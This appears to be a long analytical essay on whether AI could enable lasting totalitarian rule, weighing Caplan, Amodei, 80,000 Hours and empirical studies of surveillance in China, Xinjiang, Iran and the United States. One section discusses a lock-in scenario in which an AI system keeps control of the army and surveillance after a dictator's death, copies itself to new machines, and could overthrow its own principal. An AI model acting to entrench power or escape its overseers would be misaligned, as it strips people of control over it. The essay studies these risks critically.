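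The police can also use the same model on party officials. If AI could infer disagreement that people never express, as Amodei thinks it might, it could expose the officials who worry Caplan. But by Caplan's account, Gorbachev could take over because his colleagues failed to make holding power their top priority, not simply because they lacked information. A report on his private opinions would have helped only if they had cared enough to act on it.

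### Succession and lock-in

Most of the technologies that Caplan thought could have saved totalitarian regimes were biological. A regime might use brain scans to keep sceptics out of the party, and new psychiatric drugs to make people docile without making them much less productive. It could test for genes linked to independent thinking, or breed loyal citizens and raise them in state orphanages. Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if scientists had found a way to keep them in peak condition forever.

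AI offers another way for a regime to survive its leader's death. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could direct an AI system to go on pursuing his goals after he dies, and give it control of the army, the surveillance system and cybersecurity. The system could detect and correct errors in its own code, exist in many copies and move to new machines as old ones wear out, so its instructions need never change. This is the main mechanism people have in mind when they say AI could cause lock-in. 80,000 Hours describes *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, as the most extensive discussion it has seen of whether a ruler could entrench control with AI.

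Such a regime would be fully AI-led, because no human would be in charge after the dictator's death. It would also depend on the very strong assumption that the system would keep acting as he intended. Error correction keeps the code the same, but the same code can behave in unexpected ways when circumstances change. An instruction to protect the party, for example, would mean little once everyone who understood the party was dead. The dictator could test the system during his lifetime, but he could not check how it would behave a century later, and giving it control of the army early enough to test it properly would also give it the power to overthrow him.

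One answer is that the world need not change much. Caplan observes that a global regime could follow the rule "Avoid all change", which is easier to apply than a rule against only the changes that threaten it. A system governing a stagnant world would meet fewer surprises. But this helps only a regime that has already got rid of its rivals, because a regime with rivals would fall behind them. A less ambitious dictator could use AI only to vet possible successors. This would require less capable technology, but it would leave power with a human who may change his mind.

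### Rivals abroad

An AI-assisted regime could escape foreign competition by conquering its rivals or by joining them under one government. Caplan thinks conquest through technology is unlikely. Nick Bostrom suggested to him that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough to do this.

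The best answer to that 2008 argument is Amodei's point about feedback. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so a small lead may grow before others catch up. A country that knows how to build a system also needs the hardware, and Amodei regards chips and chipmaking tools as the greatest bottleneck. He estimates that China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing advanced chips, and he opposes selling them to China. That policy would also hold back his company's Chinese competitors, though this does not make his argument wrong.

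Nuclear weapons are a more serious obstacle, because a country facing conquest can threaten to use them. Amodei is not sure the threat would work. Powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, influence the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A regime might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, leaving no clear moment to retaliate. He acknowledges that all of this may be infeasible. A ruler planning an attack would have the same doubts, and would need to be confident of disabling nearly every weapon at the first attempt.

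Defenders can also use AI, to shoot down drones or protect their computers. Amodei agrees, provided that their AI is about as good as the attacker's, so the outcome depends on the balance of power. But even a perfect balance would protect countries only from each other. Each government could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI. Caplan's theory suggests that free countries would slowly undermine such regimes, unless autocrats ruled the whole world.

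Caplan worries more about countries forming a world government peacefully than about conquest. European countries have given up much of their sovereignty without a war, and he can imagine other regions copying them and the resulting unions eventually merging. Fear could speed this up, because people who believe that only a world authority can save them from some catastrophe may create one that later becomes totalitarian, with no free country left outside it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a similar path that begins with fear of AI-assisted terrorism. Bostrom objected that a democratic world government might protect people better than the present arrangement does. Caplan agrees that a world government would begin democratically, but sees at least a modest chance that it would not stay democratic. 80,000 Hours accepts that a world government carries this risk and that dangerous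 technologies may require international enforcement, and says it does not know how to weigh the two.

### Whether anybody would do it

V-Dem, a democracy research institute cited by 80,000 Hours, classes about half the world's countries as autocratic and a fifth as closed autocracies, where citizens cannot vote for their leaders or legislators. Very few of these are totalitarian, and it is not obvious why a comfortable autocrat would want totalitarian rule, since a ruler who only wants to stay in office can leave people's beliefs and private lives alone. Caplan notes that authoritarian rule has proved durable, and that even the leaders of totalitarian movements tend to lose interest in remaking human nature and concentrate on keeping control.

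AI could change this calculation by making total control cheap. If watching everyone costs little more than watching a few thousand activists, a ruler who fears opposition has little reason not to watch everyone. He would still need a reason to interfere with people who pose no threat to him, which is why Caplan counts radical ideologies as a separate risk factor. The argument holds even if most autocrats don't want total control, because one who did would be enough if he ruled the right country.

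Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to impose totalitarian rule, because China combines advanced AI, autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may even be the default outcome there. He ranks second the democracies with advanced AI, whose safeguards against turning the army on the public may fail when AI tools need so few people to operate them. His third group is undemocratic countries that have large data centres but no leading AI companies of their own. The fourth is AI companies, including his own, which have the expertise and daily contact with millions of users but lack the powers of a state. The Chinese government rejects such descriptions of its rule and defends its surveillance on security grounds.

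Some critics object to Amodei's conclusion from this ranking that democracies must arm themselves with AI. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the argument "strange", since he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's repression. American weapons would presumably do little for them. Amodei would answer that a government with much better AI could threaten other countries too, and that autocracies export their surveillance technology. That answer depends on the case for conquest, which is one of the less certain parts of the argument. His second category also gives the critics some support, because a democracy's next government would inherit any weapons built for defence.

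### How likely the whole path is

Caplan put a number on his fears. Caplan gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He also said how other developments would change the figure:

| If this happens | His probability |
|---|---|
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
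| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

People now quote the 5% in discussions of AI, but it was not an estimate of what AI might do. AI appears in the political part of his argument only in the footnote where he doubts that it would lead to conquest. His figures are also hard to reconcile with his view that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If the risk would be 25% with only one country remaining, an overall risk of 5% allows at most a 20% chance of that happening. Perhaps he expects a world government under which separate countries survive. He did not claim much precision, and he wrote on the blog site Econlib that anyone the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously.

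80,000 Hours does make AI central, and arrives at a lower number for roughly the next century. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group tries it, and a 5% chance that they succeed:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.3%

This estimate is closer to Caplan's than it looks, because a 5% risk spread evenly over ten centuries is about 0.5% per century. However, Caplan expected little danger at first, and the two estimates define the outcome differently. 80,000 Hours includes cases in which a regime entrenches itself in one large country and never conquers the others.

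The 5% chance of success is low because a would-be permanent ruler has to solve hard technical problems, overcome resistance at home and abroad, and anticipate social and technical changes over a very long time. New technology may also help his opponents share information and organise. Other governments have a strong interest in stopping him, and 80,000 Hours suggests that part of NATO's military spending, which totalled almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, could be counted as going towards preventing this. It says it chose a low estimate partly because it expects people to resist, so the estimate already assumes that they will take the threat seriously.

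The result depends heavily on guesses that nobody can test. If the technology has a 50% chance of working, a leader has a 50% chance of trying, and he would then have a 20% chance of success, the result is 5% instead of 0.3%. The three chances are also probably not independent, since more leaders would try if the technology made success easy.

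## The evidence that AI already strengthens repression

Researchers can test whether police see fewer protests after buying face recognition, and whether governments that watch people more closely arrest more of their critics. The best studies of both questions come from China, where the police have bought the technology on a huge scale and the finance ministry keeps a database of government contracts.

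### Face recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether unrest leads local governments to buy face recognition, and whether the purchases reduce later unrest. Using GDELT, a project that extracts events from news reports around the world, they counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with 7,837 face-recognition firms. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of these deals. In August 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

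The economists compared prefectures, the administrative level below the province, from quarter to quarter. When unrest rose by roughly 18 events (one standard deviation), police purchases of face recognition rose by roughly 0.7 contracts (about 0.20 standard deviations) in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so the police seem mostly to have been reacting to it.

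Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might cause both the unrest and the purchases. The economists therefore looked at unrest that the weather helped to explain. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. An algorithm chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures, combined with each other and with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Unrest that these predictors explained also led to more purchases, and the estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. The weather alone predicted local unrest poorly, so the method relies on days when people elsewhere in the country were already protesting.

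Whether the purchases work is harder to establish. Troubled places buy more face recognition, so a simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused protest. The economists asked instead whether conditions that favour protest produced less of it where the police already owned more AI. Their main estimate, with everything in standard deviations, is

effect of favourable conditions on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × stock of police AI

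A stock of zero means the average prefecture, so in a prefecture one standard deviation above the average, the same conditions raised unrest by about a quarter less. Where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half, but cameras alone did not suppress unrest.

AI that hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies bought had no significant effect of this kind. This suggests that the result is not simply due to well-run cities both buying technology and keeping their residents content. The result also barely changed after accounting for how many police each prefecture had hired.

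The estimate is imprecise, however, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. In average conditions, a larger stock of AI made hardly any difference to unrest, which suggests that face recognition helps the police contain surges but does little to reduce everyday protest. The data also come from news reports, and police who get better at finding protesters may also get better at keeping protests out of the news, which would make AI look more effective than it is. Beraja and colleagues reply that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which probably attract different degrees of censorship.

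They also say that their findings don't mean AI is the main source of China's political stability. Their data end before the 2022 demonstrations against the zero-Covid policy, which took place despite years of police spending on face recognition. Those demonstrations are consistent with the technology weakening surges of protest by a quarter rather than preventing them.

A year after buying face recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This fits, on a small scale, Forethought and Amodei's prediction that AI could let rulers rely on fewer helpers, though it is far from the robot armies in Forethought's scenarios.

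### Sales to other governments

Unrest also benefited the firms that sold the technology. In the two years after winning a first police contract that followed local unrest, a firm produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Many of these were for commercial customers. Such a firm also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues see a possible cycle in which spending on repression funds better AI, which makes repression easier.

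*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) traces where the exports went, using company announcements and news reports of 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021. Among the 100 largest economies, China had 238 export deals with 83 countries and the United States had 211 with 57.

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI than other countries, averaging 18 deals each versus 8.5. They are richer, and most of their suppliers were not Chinese. But compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales showed no such difference, even before Microsoft, IBM and Google restricted some of theirs.

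Autocracies and weak democracies were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy AI from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. The lower figure is borderline statistically significant. But the pattern did not appear in mature democracies, in purchases from the United States or in purchases of other advanced technologies. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed the same pattern, which makes it more likely that these governments wanted the AI for political control.

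Autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest saw larger declines in the quality of their elections. Beraja and colleagues think a government's decision to tighten control may have caused both the purchases and the decline, so the imports themselves may not have damaged democracy. Purchases from the United States during unrest were associated with a similar, though less certain, decline, which fits this explanation better than one that depends on something specific to Chinese technology.

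In the study's most dramatic result, one of the 21 countries that imported an above-median amount of Chinese AI during periods of high unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. On a standard test (Fisher's exact test), a gap this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five, and the economists warn that the sample is small.

All of this evidence concerns sales. A press release can show that a government bought a system, but not whether the police used it or whom they used it to find.

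### From public services to arrests

A ruler who fears an uprising can make life better for everybody or lock up the people likely to lead one. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that the choice depends on how much the ruler knows. Suppose a county has thousands of people with mild complaints and a few dozen who would organise a protest. Because people hide their opinions from a dictator, officials can't tell who the organisers are. They can build a clinic, which won't win over the organisers but may satisfy enough of the others that few would join a protest. If surveillance identifies the organisers, arresting them costs less than building the clinic.

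Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that the central government approved in 2001. The project began with population databases, identity tracking and internet surveillance, and later added street cameras. Counties completed their systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had one with changes over the same period in counties that did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between the two groups, but it assumes that they would have followed the same trend without the systems.

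After the systems arrived, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists. They spent less on welfare and agriculture and provided fewer other public goods. The extra security spending could partly be the cost of running the system, so the arrests are better evidence for the theory. A county might also have finished its system early because it expected trouble. Xu used several other methods to address this, including matching similar counties, and the results held.

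The police added face recognition and other AI to the Golden Shield only at a late stage, so this is mainly evidence about databases, internet monitoring and cameras. The mechanism should also apply to AI if AI is better at telling organisers from people who only complain. The theory covers only stable dictatorships without large resource revenues, as its author says. A government with enough oil money might be able to pay for both clinics and arrests.

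The theory supports both sides of the dispute about totalitarianism. Surveillance leaves citizens worse off, because they get fewer services and activists go to prison. But a government that knows who its dangerous opponents are has less reason to terrorise everyone else. Xu cites research on communist Bulgaria, where State Security replaced mass repression with surveillance and targeted arrests as its information improved. On this evidence, better information could make an authoritarian regime more secure without making it more totalitarian.

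The arrests that surveillance leads to may matter less than the activities it discourages. According to the abstract of a later talk by Xu (Rutgers' *China Calendar*, 2022), digital surveillance deters people from taking part in politics. The evidence came from experiments, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 explosion in Tianjin. Because people hardly notice this kind of surveillance, Xu expects it to spread without much resistance.

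Newer work suggests that the effect may not last. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, used two Chinese pilot projects that coincided with national social surveys. New surveillance made people significantly more compliant at first. The effect shrank as people got used to the surveillance and reassessed the risk of disobeying, and increasing the surveillance did not restore it. This finding about everyday compliance may not apply to protest, where the penalty may be prison. Still, it casts doubt on the assumption that people under constant observation will go on policing themselves.

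### From data to detention in Xinjiang

Averages across counties say little about how a particular person gets from a database into a cell. The best-documented case is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, which the regional Public Security Bureau developed. Sania and colleagues assembled much of what outsiders know about its inputs and rules, and Human Rights Watch took apart the phone app that officials used with it and published its findings in 2019. Together they give the following sequence:

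1. **Collection.** Besides the personal data described earlier, the platform takes in records from sources such as second-hand car databases. Officials add what they learn about people's religious lives, including whether somebody has preached without permission. Some of the cameras run software designed to recognise Uyghurs.
2. **Flagging.** Hand-written rules pick out people whose records look suspicious. Human Rights Watch found that using too much electricity could count. Other reported signs include emotions, facial expressions and even changes in skin pores.
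3. **Investigation.** The app tells local officials to look into a person whom the platform has flagged, and they enter what they find.
4. **Detention.** The police and other officials decide what happens to the person. Some go free and others go to prison or to a camp.

In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked Chinese bulletin, which said the platform had identified 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. The bulletin said the authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of the total. The Chinese government called the leaked documents fabricated. It describes the camps as vocational training centres that were part of a campaign against terrorism and extremism.

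If the bulletin is genuine, the platform helped the state detain a very large number of people. It is less clear how much of this depended on AI, since the flagging rules were simple and people did nearly everything else. A state without facial recognition cameras could have detained Uyghurs based on mosque attendance and informers' reports, as earlier governments did with other minorities. The technology probably allowed the authorities to check far more people than officials could have on paper, but nobody has a comparison region to show how many more.

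Sania and colleagues found that the platform began with a pilot whose results the authorities never disclosed, and list it among the systems that are still expanding. They also note that investigators have uncovered more about how this platform works technically than anyone has published about Flock Safety's licence-plate network in the United States.

### Language models as censors and informers

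Most of the data in these studies come from before 2022, when language models were much weaker. Systematic evidence about how governments use the newer models is much scarcer, and a good part of it comes from the companies that make them.

OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had banned accounts whose users wanted help with software for monitoring social media. The users claimed that the software sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. In October 2025 OpenAI described another user who asked for help planning a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the October allegations groundless. A developer sees only what people ask its model to do, so these cases are good evidence of what the users wanted but weak evidence that either system worked. People who want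 to spy on Uyghurs also have strong reasons to use a Chinese model instead, and OpenAI would not see those requests.

In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that receives much of its money from governments, published a report on AI in China. Its researchers showed politically sensitive pictures to Chinese AI models, which often left out or softened the sensitive content in their responses. This is direct evidence that the models themselves are censored. The institute also reported that Chinese technology companies sell AI censorship tools to other businesses, and that Chinese developers are building language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, which could help the state read conversations in languages that few of its censors understand. These other findings mostly show that AI is being adopted, and the institute did not measure whether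 anyone's political views changed.

The journalist James Ball makes a broader claim about what existing models can do. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) imagines a wave of protests against immigration raids in an American city. In his scenario, the FBI has spent months running hundreds of AI characters that pose as local residents and have talked their way into the private group chats where people plan the protests. Software matches the members' usernames to their real names, using data that federal agencies have bought legally. The police know whom they want to arrest before anyone reaches the street.

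Ball says this is hypothetical, but argues that the technology it needs is already in wide use and that only "policy and budget priorities" now prevent it. He worked on the *Guardian*'s coverage of Edward Snowden, who revealed in 2013 how much data the US National Security Agency was collecting. At the time, the agency could point to just one success for its programme, a case involving an $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. It had far more data than it could analyse. Language models can do much of that reading, as the earlier calculation about East Germany suggests.

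Ball's argument is strongest on the reading, because matching accounts to names is ordinary database work, and weakest on the infiltration, because a fake neighbour has to convince suspicious people who may insist on meeting in person. He supports the wider claim with interviews with police, former intelligence officers and people in the technology industry, who are well placed to know what their tools can do. But the claim is about capability, and nobody has observed a government deciding to use the tools together in this way.

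### Six systems under different governments

If democracies are already building the same kind of system, fewer steps separate them from Ball's scenario. To find out whether they are, Sania and colleagues compared six systems, chosen to cover a range of political regimes. Each had credible evidence of machine learning and enough public documentation in English. The six were Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States, Britain's face-recognition vans, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, Israel's Lavender, the platform in Xinjiang and Moscow's Sfera. The researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its current use, and looked for features that served any of six characteristics of authoritarianism.

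| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity | The executive's monopoly of force and other compulsion | Lavender recommended people in Gaza as military targets |
| Accountability erosion | Weaker or missing oversight | Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts police and intelligence agencies |
| Symbolic safeguards | Checks that exist but do not constrain anyone | Police must log a reason for searching Flock's data, but often enter something vague |
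| Information control | Monopoly or manipulation of information, including invasive surveillance | The Xinjiang platform pools data from public and private life |
| Anticipatory repression | Coercion before anyone has acted | Moscow police reportedly arrested past protesters ahead of large holidays |
| Boundary control | Categories that exclude a group | Cameras in Xinjiang run software to detect Uyghurs |

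The researchers had expected the enabling features to differ significantly between democracies, autocracies and regimes in between, but only the combinations of features varied, and that variation did not follow regime type. Centralised systems such as Sfera escaped oversight because the executive controlled them. Flock's network escaped oversight because responsibility is spread among the company, the police and thousands of private customers, and no single body can shut the network down.

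Lavender fits poorly in the sample because it is a military system that a democracy used on people who are not its citizens. Investigative journalists reported that Israeli analysts spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender recommended as a target, and checked only that the person was male. The Israeli military says that analysts verify every target against international law and its own directives. On either account, Lavender is better evidence of how a government conducts war than of how it rules its own population.

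Six cases cannot settle whether regime type matters, and Sania and colleagues warn against generalising from them. The selection also makes the cases more likely to look similar, because a system had to involve surveillance, predictive policing or control of information to be included. And the comparison counts a feature the same way whether it leads to a badly kept search log or a night in a Moscow police station. It therefore supports the claim that democracies build systems that a repressive government could use, but not the stronger claim that people are equally likely to suffer repression under either kind of government.

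If design matters as much as Sania and colleagues think, engineers could help limit repression. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a paper by Fazl Barez and others at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, recommends three kinds of protection: techniques that keep personal data private, models whose reasoning people can inspect, and tools that help the public evade or confuse surveillance. Barez and his co-authors say that public-sector systems almost never have safeguards switched on by default, but also that hardly anyone has measured how often safeguards are used, so the first claim must rest on impressions.

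Their diagnosis fits some systems better than others. They describe modern surveillance as black-box models that make decisions with no human involved, but in Xinjiang the rules were simple and officials investigated the people the platform flagged. Making a model easier to inspect would have done little for a Uyghur whose offence was donating to a mosque, because the rule used against him was easy to understand. Limits on collecting and combining data would have helped more.

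### Linked data and immigration enforcement in the United States

American immigration enforcement is a current test of what happens when a democracy combines data that different bodies collected for different purposes. Some of the data are privately owned. Businesses and homeowners' associations that use Flock's licence-plate cameras, for example, own the records those cameras collect. According to Sania and colleagues, informal sharing with law enforcement has given federal agencies a way round state laws that restrict the use of such records.

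Other data come from the government itself. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing records with each other, saying this would prevent waste and fraud. The next month the tax authority agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the addresses of people it was looking for. ICE also agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for a system to help it choose whom to deport and track who had left.

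ICE asked the tax authority about 1.28 million people and received some 47,000 addresses in August 2025. The government argued that tax law allows such disclosures for criminal investigations and that it was enforcing immigration laws that Congress had passed. Opponents replied that the law protects taxpayers' confidentiality and that immigrants had relied on that protection when paying tax for decades. One federal judge in Washington refused to block the data-sharing agreement in May 2025, but another suspended the sharing in a separate case that November, finding it probably unlawful.

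The case matters here for two reasons, although matching names to addresses needs no AI and deporting people who are in a country illegally is not in itself political repression. First, people gave information to one part of the state for an ordinary purpose, and another part used it to find and detain them. Sania and colleagues call this the co-optation of administrative data, and it also happened in Xinjiang and Moscow. Second, opponents could go to court, obtain the figures and get an order against the government, which no Uyghur has been able to do about the platform in Xinjiang.

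### Use, effects and total control

People on both sides of the dispute tend to cite very different kinds of evidence as if they all showed the same thing. The table separates three claims: that governments use the technology, that it changes how people dissent or obey, and that it moves a society towards total control.

| Evidence | Use | Effect on dissent or obedience | Movement towards total control |
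|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues, on China | Yes | Smaller surges of unrest | Not measured |
| Beraja and colleagues, on exports | Sales only | Not measured | Weak evidence that autocracies last longer |
| Xu | Yes, mostly older technology | More arrests of activists | Not measured; the theory predicts narrower repression |
| Chen and Zhan | Yes | More compliance, which then fades | The fading counts against it |
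| Xinjiang platform | Yes | Mass detention; no measure of dissent | Closest case, in one region |
| Language models | Some, mostly from company reports | Not measured | No evidence yet |
| Sania and colleagues | Yes | Reported detentions of protesters in Moscow | Not measured |
| US immigration data | Yes | Not measured | No |

None of the studies establishes the third claim. The evidence from Xinjiang comes closest, because the state used the platform to intrude on religion and family life and detained people who had not opposed it. But repression there also relied on camps, checkpoints and many officials, and the Chinese government has not extended the whole system to the rest of the country. The export study's democratisation figures concern whether autocracies survive, and an autocracy can survive for a long time while leaving churches, businesses and private opinions alone.

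A test of the third claim would have to measure something these researchers did not, such as whether independent organisations close faster where the police buy more AI. The Chinese contract data could probably support such a study if somebody matched them to records of churches, charities and business associations. Until then, the case that AI is already producing totalitarian rule depends mostly on evidence from one region and on the inference that cheaper policing leads to total control.

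## Why AI-assisted repression may fall short of total control

To control people completely, a government would have to find its opponents before they acted. Face recognition can't do that by itself, because it only shows who someone is. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI can identify known people in controlled places, filter messages with predictable wording and sort leads for human reviewers. They think it is far less reliable at picking out dangerous people from millions the police have no reason to suspect. If they are right, more cameras and better models will not turn efficient policing into total control.

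### The calibration dilemma

Like face recognition, a system that predicts threats needs a threshold, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as dangerous. If the threshold is low, police will punish innocent people by mistake, and those people and their families may turn against the regime, but if it is high, real opponents go unnoticed. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma", and they don't expect better engineering to remove it.

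Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that in China the dilemma has become bureaucratic. Since March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, has required large platforms to file details of any recommendation system that could affect public opinion, and to update the filing when the system changes. Major changes can lead to a security review. Anastasopoulos and Lian interpret this process as a continual struggle over how much error the state can tolerate. The filings show that the government wants to supervise how these systems are set, but they are weaker evidence of a struggle over error. They also concern what platforms recommend to users, not whom the police arrest.

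### The arithmetic of rare opponents

Suppose that a city of 1,000,000 people contains 100 who would organise a protest. The police have a system that marks 99% of organisers and wrongly marks 1% of everybody else:

100 × 0.99 = 99 organisers

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 other people

Only 99 of the 10,098 people marked, about 1%, are organisers. The system classifies 99% of the population correctly, but organisers are so rare that the people it marks by mistake far outnumber them. Anastasopoulos and Lian use an even lower base rate (the share of the population that the police are looking for) of ten threats in a million people. At the same error rates, about one in a thousand marked people would be a threat.

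The result depends heavily on how many innocent people the system marks:

| Organisers marked | Others wrongly marked | Total marked | Share who are organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 50,094 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 1% | 10,098 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1,099 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 199 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 1,060 | 6% |

The last row is closer to what happens when the police raise the threshold without improving the system. False positives fall by nine-tenths, but 40 of the 100 organisers escape. (The 60% is an invented figure, like the others.)

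Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. The formula is fixed, but a much more accurate system would give a very different answer, as the fourth row shows. It is unclear whether any system could be that accurate about people who are trying to hide, and police forces rarely publish their error rates.

A second check also helps. If the police put the 10,098 people through another test with the same error rates, 98 organisers and 100 others would remain, so organisers would make up about half the list. But this works only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. A student who reads banned history for an essay will probably be flagged by any program that scans her messages. If the second test clears only half of the innocent people, about 5,000 of them remain and organisers make up about 2% of the list.

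An independent check usually requires people, because it depends on different evidence, such as an interview or a neighbour's report. At one working day per case, 10,098 cases would occupy about 46 officers for a year. If the system produced a new list of that size every month, the city would need about 550 officers. The Stasi, at its 1989 ratio of staff to population, would have had some 5,700 people in a city of this size. A determined police state could find enough officers for the checks, so false positives alone don't make prediction useless to it.

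Opponents also learn which words or movements attract attention, and then use coded language, leave their phones at home or meet in person. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation by the economist Charles Goodhart that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A system that catches 99% of organisers in its first month may catch far fewer a year later. The police can treat a phone left at home as suspicious, but that would also flag the many innocent people who forget theirs.

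### Threshold whiplash and the end of zero-covid

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that regimes swing between the two kinds of error. China's central government judges local officials on stability, which gives them reason to target people broadly and manipulate the figures. When the public reacts, it abruptly loosens the rules and tries to repair the damage with propaganda. They call this cycle "threshold whiplash", and their main example is China's zero-covid policy.

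During the pandemic, an app in China called Health Code gave each user a green, yellow or red status. A red code could stop someone from travelling, entering public places or leaving home. Some people's codes turned red without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest over their savings. The authorities in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, later punished five officials. That October, someone hung banners attacking the "dictator" on a Beijing bridge, and in November people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper in protest. On 7 December Beijing announced its most sweeping relaxation of the pandemic rules, and it later punished some of the protesters.

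The sequence fits the theory, but the case is weaker evidence about AI than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest. Health Code sorted people by their risk of infection, so a wrong red code was not a failed prediction of dissent. The Henan officials deliberately misused the app. The government also faced other pressures, including the economic strain that Anastasopoulos and Lian mention. The Omicron variant was spreading so easily that lockdowns no longer contained it. Beijing had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, two weeks before the largest protests, and the government said it changed course because the virus had become less dangerous. The episode is good evidence that a rigid rule, applied automatically to a whole population, can make very many people angry at once, but it doesn't separate the app's effect from that of the lockdowns.

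Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studies Chinese policing, has a simpler explanation for why the protests surprised the government. They began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and the police in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing. He thinks copycat protests become likely if a government fails to act within 24 hours. If he is right, the weak point was the chain of command, and better prediction would not have fixed it.

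### Regimes that can tolerate mistakes

The calibration dilemma holds only if punishing innocent people harms the regime. A regime that rules by terror may lose very little by doing so. In 1937 Stalin's government gave each region a quota of people to shoot or imprison. According to the leaked bulletin from Xinjiang, which the Chinese government calls fabricated, officials there detained most of the people the platform flagged, which suggests that false positives did not much trouble them either.

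False positives also weaken deterrence less than the 1% figure suggests. Terror stops deterring people only when obedience no longer offers much protection. In the example above, an organiser has a 99% chance of ending up on the list, compared with 1% for anyone else, so giving up organising makes a person much safer even though nearly everyone on the list is innocent.

Most of the evidence for this reply is old, but events in Iran in January 2026 bear on part of it. After the 2022 protests, the government had installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women kept defying the rules and that the cameras did not prevent the largest protests since 1979. In their account, the regime survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. Iranian officials gave a much lower figure and blamed foreign-backed terrorists.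 The case suggests that a regime can outlast enormous public anger if its forces are willing to shoot, and that AI had not given this regime anything close to total control.

Repression may also be harder to extend to a whole country. In Xinjiang, it fell mainly on minorities in one region. If the Chinese state wrongly flagged 1% of the country's population, it would have to deal with about 14 million people, many of them related to officials, soldiers and police.

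### Informants and the cost of labour

In *The Sentinel State*, Pei (2023) argues that Chinese surveillance, although famous for its technology, depends above all on labour. Talking to Cheung (2024) in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, he estimated that mass surveillance programmes cover 0.76% to 0.91% of the population, or roughly 11 to 13 million people. He thinks a worse economy could overwhelm the system if it doubled the number of potential troublemakers.

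After decades of investment in cameras and databases, China still has as many as 15 million informants by Pei's estimate, or about one for every 93 people. East Germany's Stasi had one for every 85, although the comparison is rough because Pei counts several kinds of informant. The most numerous are ordinary residents whom local party bodies seem to run. Only about 3% of the information they supply concerns "enemies" such as dissidents or members of the banned Falun Gong movement. The rest is about what is going on in society.

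The police also have their own spies, about whom much less is known. According to a police gazette from Shaanxi province, about 10% infiltrate suspected gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, about 40% watch places such as libraries and railway stations, and the other half pass on whatever they hear. These figures come from one province and may not hold nationally, but the work described depends on spies being present and trusted.

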